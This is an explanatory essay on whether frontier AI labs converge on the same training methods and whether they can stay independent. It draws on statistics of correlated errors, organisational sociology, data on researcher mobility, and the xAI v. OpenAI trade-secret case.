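# Why frontier AI labs converge on the same methods, and whether they can stay independent

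## Frontier labs, their methods, and what independence means

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Only a few companies do this, because training one model takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and expert labour. These labs are rivals, but they hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers, compete on the same tests and get their computing power from the same few suppliers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* likened frontier AI to "a single, tightly connected ecosystem", whose members invest in one another and buy one another's services while competing for staff and customers.

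It is therefore unclear whether several companies are making separate attempts at building AI or something closer to one attempt under several names. This matters when, for example, a hospital uses one lab's model to check the work of another lab's model, because the check does little good if both tend to miss the same things.

### The companies

As of December 2026, three American companies make the strongest public models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Their order depends on the month and the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. On 27 October the best Claude model scored 58, the best GPT model 57 and the best Gemini model 50, and Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked a newer Anthropic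 model first of 74, with a score of 65. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) instead ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

Two more American companies, Meta (Muse Spark) and SpaceXAI (Grok), train their own large models. The main Chinese labs are Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM). These three are known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and inspect. Their highest-scoring model in the October ranking was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

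Which companies count as frontier labs is a matter of judgement. The number would range from three under a strict definition to eight under a generous one. The longer list is more useful for studying convergence, because a company that is behind has more reason to copy.

### How labs make a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. To build a model, a lab must choose an architecture (the arrangement of the calculations) and then find good values for the parameters.

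Most of that search happens in pretraining. The lab gathers a huge body of text and code, filters out what it considers junk, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one hundredth. After each batch of text, the training software slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the penalty. It does this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of accelerators (chips built for this kind of arithmetic) running for weeks or months. Few companies can afford to get such a run wrong, so teams try their ideas on small models first and keep the ones that still seem to help as the models grow.

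A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Labs usually train it on worked examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a grader scores the attempts. If a model tries a mathematics problem sixteen times and gets it right four times, the software adjusts the parameters to make the steps in those four attempts more likely and the steps in the other twelve less likely. The grader can be an answer key for mathematics or a set of automatic checks for code. For qualities like tone or helpfulness, it is often a second model trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning produces reasoning models, which are language models that have learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Labs have a lot of freedom in choosing which tasks to set and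 what the grader should reward.

Labs test their models throughout this process. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, partly to see whether a change in training helped and partly to compare themselves with rivals. They also test for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, sometimes with outsiders taking part. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to leave time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July 2026.

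When a company releases a model, it either sells access over the internet and keeps the weights private, or publishes the weights. Either way, its competitors can start using the model the same day.

A lab's method consists of its choices of architecture, training data, training procedure and tests. All eight companies follow the four stages in outline, so any real differences between them must be in the details.

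### Two kinds of independence

Two labs can be independent in two senses. Independence of process means that their teams choose methods without learning of or copying each other's choices. Independence of error means that knowing one lab's finished system has failed on a case does not make it more likely that the other's will fail on it too. Either kind of independence can exist without the other.

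Suppose two clerks add up the same box of receipts. The second learned the job from the first, and they use the same method, in the same order, on the same kind of calculator, so their processes are not independent. But if their only mistakes are slips of the finger, they will slip on different receipts, and knowing that one clerk's total is wrong won't help the manager judge whether the other's is.

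Suppose two clerks who have never met add up the same receipts, one with a spreadsheet and the other on paper. A smudge on one receipt makes a 7 look like a 1. Both clerks read it as a 1, so both totals are six dollars short. Because the totals agree, a manager who compares them won't discover the error.

Both situations have a counterpart in AI. Two labs that never communicated could train on the same mistaken web page, while labs with identical recipes could produce models that make different mistakes if chance differences in training (random starting values, the order of the data) mattered enough. Researchers have compared the errors of many models to measure how far either happens.

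### What independence is worth

Independence of process helps mainly in search, when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose five teams each have a 20% chance of finding one that works. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five follow the same hunch, it stays at 20%. Keeping the teams apart does not guarantee the higher figure, because teams with the same schooling may well arrive at the same hunch on their own.

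One system can check another more reliably when their errors are independent. Suppose three systems are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together once in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they err on the same cases, all three are wrong once in 20, which is 400 times as often, even though each system is just as accurate. The gap is smaller for a majority vote, which is wrong about once in 138 cases with independent errors and once in 20 with identical errors, so in the second case the two extra systems add nothing.

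Real systems usually fall somewhere in between, and this can happen without any copying. Suppose three systems never fail on the nine cases in ten that are easy, and each independently has a 50% chance of failing on each of the rest. Each system is wrong 5% of the time overall, but all three fail together once in 80 cases (a tenth times an eighth), a hundred times as often as under full independence. This happens only because the same cases are hard for all of them. A high rate of joint failure is therefore weak evidence of copying, unless one knows how often unrelated systems would fail together.

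Statisticians have a compact way to express how much correlation costs. Let n systems make errors with the same variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them: 0 when the errors are unrelated, 1 when they move in lockstep. The sum of the n errors then has a variance made up of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). For m independent systems the same quantity would be just σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent systems:

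n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three systems with r = 0.5 count as 1.5 independent ones. Eight count as about 1.8, and adding more hardly helps because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Even at r = 0.1, eight systems count as fewer than five independent ones. In the example with the easy and hard cases, r is about 0.47. If the correlation differs from pair to pair, the average over all pairs replaces r.

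The denominator, called the design effect, comes from surveys and medical trials, where people from the same school or clinic tend to resemble one another. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, a note in the medical journal *BMJ*, gives the example of a trial with 50 referrals from each medical practice and a correlation of only 0.019. The design effect is 1.93, so the trial needs almost twice as many patients as one that assigns patients to treatment individually. If the correlation is 1, additional people at the same site add no information, so the effective sample size is the number of sites, as PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* points out.

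The formula applies when several models each give a number, such as a forecast or a grade, and somebody takes the mean. It does not give the chance that all of them fail at once. Suppose again that three systems are each wrong 5% of the time, and that whenever two of them fail on a case, the third does too. If this happens once in 400 cases, the errors of each pair are exactly uncorrelated, since 5% of 5% is one in 400. The formula then counts the group as three independent systems, even though all three fail together 20 times as often as independent systems would. The correlation r also leaves out any offset that is the same in every case. If three kitchen scales all read ten grams heavy, their remaining errors may be unrelated, but averaging the readings does not remove the ten grams.

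### Why organisations grow alike

Sociologists were asking why organisations resemble one another long before AI labs existed. Around 1980, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, then at Yale, noticed that fields with many different kinds of organisations tended to become less varied. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), they called this process institutional isomorphism. They argued that once a set of organisations has settled into a recognisable field, people who rationally try to change their own organisation end up making it more like the rest.

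DiMaggio and Powell described three forces behind this convergence. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a government or a funder. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When nobody can tell what works, copying a respected competitor is a defensible choice. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people who trained in the same way and move between employers bring the same idea of how to do the job properly.

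One of their cases, retold in Harrison's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (2024), was WNET, New York's public television station. WNET relied on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut sharply, and its managers had good reason not to upset critics in Washington. The station had many small departments that ran themselves. The managers brought in consultants, who recommended the kind of more top-down structure they spread from client to client, and the station ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

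Under uncertainty, frontier labs would copy one another through papers, rival products, and common tests and data suppliers. Researchers who move between labs would spread shared professional training. Labs would also face pressure from the owners of the chips, cloud computing and capital they depend on.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (Powell, 2023), a lecture that reuses the old title, sets a condition on the theory. Where competition is fierce and weak performers fail, competition alone makes organisations in the same niche similar. The three institutional forces matter where competition is too weak to do this. The theory may still apply to frontier labs, even though they compete hard, because competition can weed out bad methods only if someone can tell which methods are bad. A lab that changes five things in one enormous training run may never learn which of them helped. In that respect,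 the labs may be more like WNET than they appear.

Powell also listed the objections he would now raise as a reviewer of the 1983 paper. One was that coercive isomorphism sounds a lot like resource dependence, the theory that organisations bend to whoever controls the things they need. Resource dependence may better describe a lab that is short of chips. Powell also asked whether the same forces could make organisations less alike, for instance when groups of professionals with different ideas of good work clash. An example would be researchers who leave a lab because they disagree with its approach and start another.

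## Three explanations of why the labs look alike

New televisions, phones and cars look much more alike than old ones did. *The Convergence of Design* (Wroblewski, 2026) compares old and new models and collects the reasons people give for the change. Some blame copying, or a supply chain that makes only certain designs affordable. Others think the products have got closer to their purpose, so that televisions, which are for watching a picture, are now nearly all screen. Air resistance pushes cars towards the same few shapes, whoever designs them. Similarly, crustaceans have repeatedly evolved a crab-like form without copying one another. Photographs of the products can't show which explanation is right, because each cause would lead to much the same designs.

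Some people think frontier labs are alike because they are in constant contact. Others think the labs face a common problem with few good solutions, so they would end up alike even without contact. Still others doubt that the labs are so alike, or at least not in the things that matter. Whether the labs can stay independent depends a lot on who is right.

### Contact

The contact explanation starts from the channels through which one lab's choices come to resemble another's: people, papers and products, shared tests and data suppliers, and shared chips and clouds. Channels like these connect the labs into what Axios described as a single ecosystem.

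Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether labs with less computing power can compete, lists several ways methods spread between companies. Researchers gossip, change employers, or reconstruct a rival's method from public information. A lab can also use distillation, training its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The richest labs also take ideas from outside, by reading the academic literature and hiring from universities. But copying has limits. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They wouldn't need so many experiments if they could copy a finished method from a rival.

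Contact can also affect what a lab is willing to try. In February 2026, many staff left xAI, the maker of Grok, around the time of its merger with SpaceX. Field (2026) spoke to two former employees for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. One complained that the company never got past catching up with its rivals. The other said there was "almost zero risky bet" and that xAI would not attempt anything nobody had done before. This resembles DiMaggio and Powell's mimetic pressure.

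The engineer Vahid Kazemi gave a blunter reason for leaving in a post on X that Field quotes: "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring". Kazemi announced a new venture because "there's room for more creativity". If Kazemi is right, the labs have passed over other workable methods, which contradicts the view that the problem dictates the solution. But Kazemi was about to start a company, which is easier to justify if the existing ones are all alike. And the two people Field spoke to had left a lab that was behind, while the leading labs may take more risks.

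Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". He explains why in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post he drafted and a co-author, Anders, edited. His main reason is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. If the leading labs had important secret techniques, the gap should be wider. A good objection, which the post includes in a footnote, is that open-weight developers probably relied heavily on distillation. They could have copied what the leaders' models can do without learning how the leaders did it, in which case the small gap is weaker evidence that the leaders have few secrets.

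Shlegeris also reports that he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another, and guesses that working inside a lab would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months ahead. But he knows of relatively little that was common knowledge across the frontier companies while still unknown to the public. This is a bit surprising if private talk makes the labs alike, because they should then have built up a stock of shared secrets. It suggests that the labs learn from each other mostly in the open, through papers, products and published weights.

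People who hold the contact view should be optimistic about independence, at least in principle. If contact made the labs alike, cutting the channels would let them drift apart. In the earlier five-team example, separation would raise the chance of at least one success towards 67%. But cutting the channels could be very hard, especially if the important ones are public.

### A common problem

On the common-problem view, the labs would converge even if they had never heard of one another. They would still want a system that predicts text and solves problems, find most of their text on the same internet, and use chips that obey the same physics.

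Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, attributes the similarity mainly to data. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why models from different companies are so similar even when their training data may not overlap. Sutskever answered that perhaps the datasets overlap more than it seems. He thinks pretrained models are "pretty much the same" because companies train them on the same data. Two teams that download the same web pages can therefore build similar models without any contact.

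Some of the technical choices also follow from arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about C = 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A lab with a fixed budget C can therefore choose a large model and little text, or a small model and a lot of text. Suppose that the model's average penalty for its predictions exceeds the lowest achievable value by

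A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵃ

where A, B and a are constants that depend on the text and the architecture. The left-hand term is the cost of having too few parameters and the right-hand term is the cost of having too little text. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero shows that the penalty is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

D/N = (B/A)^(1/a)

In this simplified case, the best number of tokens per parameter doesn't depend on the budget, so a lab with a hundred times the computing power should build a model ten times as large and train it on ten times as much text. If the two terms had different exponents, the best ratio would change with the budget. But at any given budget it would still depend on the text and architecture, and any competent team could measure it with a series of small training runs.

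Google DeepMind published a result of this kind, the Chinchilla scaling laws, in 2022. According to Shlegeris, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew it. One would expect this if labs working on the same problem reach the same answer independently, but also if someone leaked the result. Shlegeris does not explain how they knew.

The physics of computing narrows the choices further. In *Reiner Pope* (Patel, 2026), the chip expert Reiner Pope explains at a blackboard how labs train and run their models. Patel called it "shocking" how much one can deduce about the labs from "a handful of equations" and the prices they charge. For instance, a chip that generates text for one user spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. Fetching them once for many users takes hardly any longer, so serving users in batches is more efficient, and any lab can see this without learning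 it from a rival. If an outsider can work out what a lab is probably doing from equations and public prices, then so can another lab.

On a more ambitious version of this view, the models themselves also converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) argues that neural networks arrive at the same internal representations even when their data and training algorithms differ.

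The physics and contact explanations are not always easy to separate. Wroblewski notes that engineers design planes around airports, which are not laws of nature. Accelerators may shape the labs' methods in the same way. How fast a chip can fetch data, compared with how fast it can calculate, depends partly on what a few manufacturers decided to build. Someone on the contact side could fairly say that a method that succeeds because it suits Nvidia's chips has succeeded because everybody buys from Nvidia. Someone on the physics side could reply that moving data takes time and energy on any chip, so a different manufacturer would have changed little beyond the details. That reply is hard to test while so few companies make accelerators.

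Reasoning models are another mixed case. After OpenAI released the first one, o1, several labs followed within months. Epoch AI suggests that this may be a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab shows that something can be done and the others then pour effort into doing it too. Sutskever expects the same of future breakthroughs. He told Patel that rivals won't know how the new system works, but they will know "that something different is possible". In such a case, rivals learn through contact only that the thing can be done, and they have to work out how themselves. If they still end up with the same method, that supports the common-problem view.

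On this view, keeping teams apart achieves little. They would have independence of process but still arrive at the same approach, so the five teams' chance of success would stay at 20%. Sutskever thinks that "eventual convergence on the technical approach is probably going to happen", but he only partly fits this view. His company is pursuing a different approach in the meantime, and he sounds more like Kazemi when he says that the whole industry fixed on self-improving AI because there are "fewer ideas than companies", even though there was something better to build.

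### Lasting difference

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the models differ more than this section has suggested so far. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he compared AI with cloud computing, where a few large companies sell nearly interchangeable services. "Models are more differentiated than cloud," he said. In his view, Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different things, including different types of coding. Amodei was explaining why AI companies should be able to earn a profit, and a company can charge more for something customers can't get elsewhere. He therefore has an interest in the claim, though he also knows the models well.

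The differences would have to come mostly from what labs do after pretraining. Sutskever thinks pretrained models are nearly the same. He told Patel that they start to differ in reinforcement learning and other later training, because different people design it differently. He also expects competition to push companies to specialize in different kinds of complicated work, such as litigation. Despite his doubts about secret sauce, Shlegeris makes an exception for character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. The public knows very little about how frontier companies do it, or how they combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable.

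Hardware could also keep labs' methods different. Google designs its own accelerators, and The Information reports that it is planning a "Frozen" chip to run its models much more efficiently. A lab that designs its chips and models together can use methods that would be too slow on other labs' hardware.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure what a developer's private know-how is worth. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimated the computing power behind each one with the 6 × N × D rule, and took its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of language-model ability. They then fitted the equation

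log-odds of score = constant + b × log(compute) + period + company + remainder

The period term is the same for all models from the same period, so it captures progress that the whole field shares. The company term is the same for all of a developer's models and captures whatever lets that developer get better scores than others from equal computing power, such as better data, better engineering or a stronger model to learn from.

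Which company developed a model accounted for 14–18% of the differences in score. DeepSeek used its computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times. So companies do have some proprietary advantage, but it matters much less at the frontier, where computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance. Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency varied within companies. After they allowed for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. That gap is wider than the one between Microsoft and DeepSeek, which makes it harder to think of efficiency as a fixed trait of a company.

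These figures are only indirect evidence about methods. Two labs could get different results from the same recipe because one is more skilled, or do equally well with quite different recipes. The data also end about six months after the release of o1, so they cover little of the reinforcement learning where Sutskever sees the differences emerging.

Deciding which differences matter is also difficult. Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that language models' outputs are similar in meaning but differ in form. Researchers can miss the differences in form if they rely on embedding similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Those differences may matter a great deal to a novelist choosing a writing assistant, but they don't help a hospital that wants a second opinion if both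 models make the same mistake.

If the lasting-difference view is right, the labs are already partly independent and nobody has to cut any channels. But Amodei himself told Patel that he doubted whether three or four companies' models would keep each other in check if they all "derived from the same thing". He also had doubts about whether any number of models would do so, so common origins are only part of his worry.

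### What the explanations predict

The three views lead to different expectations on four points.

| | Contact | Common problem | Lasting difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How fast methods spread** | Fast where researchers move, talk or publish; slow elsewhere | Labs find the same methods at similar times, even without a leak | Broad ideas spread fast; details of later training stay private for long periods |
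| **Whether shared tests and machines leave room for alternatives** | Little: good alternatives score badly on the tests or run slowly on the chips | Little, but the tests and chips are not to blame, because most alternatives are worse | Enough for labs to differ, especially with their own chips |
| **Whether isolated teams differ** | Yes, increasingly with time | Only in details | Yes, but teams in contact also differ |
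| **Whether models err together beyond what hard questions explain** | Yes, most of all between closely connected labs | Yes if shared data causes the convergence; much less if the task does | Less, especially in conduct and judgement |

If a method appears at four labs within three months, it may have leaked, or all four may have been working on the same problem and been ready for it. Speed alone can't distinguish these explanations. It would be more informative to know whether labs got the method sooner if they had hired people from the lab that found it. Similarly, the failure of an unusual architecture on today's chips reveals little unless someone also tries it on a chip that suits it.

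The common-problem view has two versions, which predict different errors. If models are alike because they have all come close to the best solution, their remaining failures should mostly be on questions that are hard for any system. If they are alike because they were trained on the same internet text, they should also share mistakes on easy questions. Separating the companies would not fix those shared mistakes unless they also used different data.

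These explanations are partly compatible. The common-problem view may be right about pretraining and the lasting-difference view right about what comes later, which is roughly Sutskever's position. Contact may also speed up a convergence that would have happened anyway. Isolated teams would then differ for a few years before converging, and those years could still be valuable if one team found something the others had missed.

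The real conflict between the contact and common-problem explanations is over whether a team that had never heard of a particular method would have come to it anyway. Kazemi and Amodei may disagree less than they appear to, because Kazemi was complaining about what the labs choose to build, while Amodei was describing how the finished products behave. Several companies could build the same kind of thing and still sell models with noticeably different strengths.

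## Whether researchers carry methods from lab to lab

If contact between labs makes them alike, one obvious cause is researchers changing jobs. A paper usually describes the version of a method that worked, while someone who helped develop the method also remembers the versions that failed and can help new colleagues get it running. Researchers clearly move between labs a lot, but whether they bring methods with them is much harder to establish.

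### How much researchers move

According to Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind used to brag that nobody ever left. In June 2026, two of its best-known researchers left within 48 hours of each other. To measure how common such moves have become, the British company Zeki Data tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and non-technical staff (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Zeki used only public information, compiled in August 2026, so it may have missed some people.

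Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 60% joined one of three competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) had reported a similar pattern a year earlier, using data from the venture capital firm SignalFire. Engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to join either company.

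Zeki also compared how many people each lab hired with how many it lost. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio was about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. These ratios depend on growth as well as on loyalty. If two labs of 100 researchers both lose ten in a year, but one hires 20 people and the other 150, their ratios are 2 and 15, even though their researchers were equally likely to leave. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%, so Anthropic would probably have the higher ratio even if its researchers were as likely to leave as DeepMind's.

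The growth rates may matter more for the spread of methods. If a staff grows by 152% in a year, at least 60% of its members at the end of the year (1.52/2.52) joined during that year. At OpenAI, where growth has averaged about 97%, the share would be about half. Some newcomers arrive straight from university, but many must have learned how to train models at another company.

However, counts of moves do not show that researchers brought methods with them. Zeki recorded where people worked and what they specialised in, but not what they told their new colleagues or whether the new employer changed anything as a result. People may also work on something different in the new job. John Jumper, one of the two who left DeepMind in June, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. His move to Anthropic may have little effect on how it trains Claude.

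Researchers moving between labs could even make the labs less alike. Axios reports that top researchers care about freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach, as well as money and computing power. If researchers who favor the same approach gather at the same lab, each lab becomes more committed to its own methods. Some researchers start a new company instead. David Silver, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence.

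There is some sign of this sorting at DeepMind. Over 12 months, 19.2% of the people who left specialised in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, compared with 15.6% of new hires. This is a net loss in percentage terms, as Nolan says, but not necessarily in headcount. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. DeepMind is also growing in robotics and in machine learning for science, so its mix of skills is changing while it continues to add language-model researchers.

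### What they take with them

Barret Zoph has changed labs more often than most researchers. He left OpenAI to co-found Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and went back to OpenAI in January 2026. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that two other members of the founding team, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, also went back. By June, Zoph was leaving OpenAI again. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* (2026), a list of 51 moves compiled from press reports, shows Metz joining Meta and Zoph joining Google DeepMind in August, which would be Zoph's third AI company in eight months.

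Zoph may not have carried training recipes from each company to the next. When he returned to OpenAI, he reported to Fidji Simo, who ran its product side, rather than to its head of research. Kahn and Goldman suggest that he and his two colleagues may have wanted to build products. A tally of researchers who change labs would count his return even if he never discussed how to train a model.

Noam Shazeer's career better shows what a researcher can add. In 2017, at Google, he co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He later left to build the chatbot company Character.ai. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, Google then paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team. He became a co-leader of Gemini, then left for OpenAI in June 2026.

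Google had published the Transformer, so OpenAI did not need to hire Shazeer to get it. He can add what he has learned since then. According to Axios, what the most coveted researchers offer beyond papers and code is judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists. Two more AlphaFold researchers followed Jumper to Anthropic. A group that moves together can bring working habits that a single newcomer might have to give up.

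The law lets researchers take most of this. They may use their skill and general knowledge in a new job, but they may not take their employer's code or documents, or pass on its trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A secret training recipe remains a trade secret even if the researcher has memorised it, but a company can't turn common knowledge into a trade secret by marking it confidential. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* warns companies that sue over AI secrets to separate what is secret from what the field already knows.

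Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. Suppose a researcher spends six months at one lab finding that a promising change to the architecture stops helping in large models. At the next lab, someone proposes the same change, and the researcher says it probably isn't worth trying. Much of that is ordinary professional judgement, which researchers are free to use. But detailed results can be a trade secret even when they are negative. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, on which most American states base their trade secret laws, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work.

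Such advice would be almost impossible to police, because an experiment that a lab decides not to run leaves nothing to inspect. It could still make labs more alike. In the earlier five-team example, a warning from one team could save the other four a lot of time, but it could also lead all five to abandon an idea that failed the first time only because of a bug. The researcher can pass on such a warning without giving away a recipe, unless the first lab divided up its work so strictly that few people knew what had failed.

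### Why employers cannot simply forbid it

Employers may ask researchers to sign non-compete agreements, which bar them from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce these agreements, with a few exceptions, since the nineteenth century. Its courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which elsewhere lets an employer argue that a former employee cannot avoid using its secrets in a similar job. Tishler (2026), a trade-secret lawyer, explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that California judges saw the doctrine as a way to impose non-competes indirectly.

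The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston, where courts enforced them. Engineers in California could take what they knew to a competitor or a start-up, so knowledge spread among the companies there. Each company would have liked to keep its own engineers while hiring everyone else's, but the law prevented this, so each lost some knowledge to its neighbours and gained some in return. Trade-secret law did not stop the exchange, partly because it is much harder to prove what someone has told their colleagues than where they work.

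Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, tested part of the argument by looking at which later patents cited important semiconductor patents. If knowledge stays in a region, local inventors should cite local patents more than one would otherwise expect. Almeida and Kogut found this pattern in only some regions, most clearly in Silicon Valley, and linked it to engineers moving between companies there. Citations are more informative than a count of moves because they give at least some evidence that an idea spread. That evidence is imperfect, since engineers who change jobs may cite their own earlier patents simply because they know them best.

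*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer, 2006) used survey data on college-educated men. Those in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Other Californian computer clusters had rates similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that state law matters and not just local culture. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, so a law that applies to every industry can't be the whole explanation. The study measured only moves, so it supports the first half of Gilson's argument, that people move more, but doesn't test the second half, that knowledge moves with them, which work like Almeida and Kogut's addresses.

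The patent study would be hard to repeat for frontier labs, because companies rarely patent training recipes they want to keep secret. But the conditions Gilson described are all present. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have their headquarters a short drive away.

DeepMind's London staff work under different rules. English courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain, and paid them during that time. If Shlegeris is roughly right that working inside a lab is like seeing 2.5 months ahead, most of what a leaver knew would be public before a year-long non-compete ended, though their judgement and experience would lose much less of their value. The figures Nolan reports don't separate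 DeepMind's staff in London from those in California, so they can't show how well the restrictions work.

### xAI v. OpenAI

In California, then, a lab that believes a rival has taken its methods usually has to sue over trade secrets. According to xAI, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in summer 2025. xAI alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code and other confidential material. It sued Li in August and OpenAI in September. In the first case, the court temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its files were deleted. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, so Li never started there.

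Judge Rita Lin first dismissed the case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. The Daily Journal reports that Lin thought xAI might have a claim against a couple of its former employees, but not against OpenAI, the only defendant. The complaint described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, not what OpenAI did. Tishler lists the kinds of facts that could have supported a claim against OpenAI, such as a recruiter telling candidates to bring confidential material, OpenAI making a job conditional on it, or signs of xAI's secrets in OpenAI's products.

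In March, xAI tried again, this time focusing on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Li had worked on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, and OpenAI had asked him to present a past project to engineers in the same area. According to xAI, his slides covered its training recipes, which ones worked best, and the problems it had run into. Sharing such knowledge could make two labs' methods more alike.

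Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She wrote that asking candidates about their previous work is routine in hiring and does not amount to encouraging them to reveal secrets. If it did, employers would risk a lawsuit whenever they asked. xAI also had to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that Li was disclosing trade secrets. The word "confidential" on the first slide was not enough, because xAI had not said that Li showed the slide to anyone, and the interviewers could have taken the word to refer to Li's agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private.

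Lin held that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had known. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company misappropriates a secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it, and acquiring it requires some active conduct. Lin found that xAI had alleged at most that OpenAI passively received the information.

Lin decided that the alleged facts would not amount to a violation even if they were true. A judge does not decide at this stage whether they are true, so the ruling does not establish what Li told OpenAI. It does show that a lab in California may lawfully invite a rival's engineer to discuss the technical side of a recent project, and that the lab is not liable just because it hears a secret. The case also shows another weakness in counts of moves between labs. Because Li never worked at OpenAI, a study of employment records would find no move, even if he had described every recipe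 in detail.

xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal the dismissal. OpenAI meanwhile asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. In its opening brief, summarised in MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026), xAI argued that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" and given bad actors a way to escape liability.

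If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used what it received. Beck Reed Riden doubts that an outsider could prove this, because even the companies that build these models don't fully understand how they work. In other industries, courts have relied on indirect evidence. A judge blocked the self-driving company AllRide from using a rival's code partly because AllRide had shown advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after a key employee left the rival. In another case, a company's software had the same odd bugs as the product it had allegedly copied.

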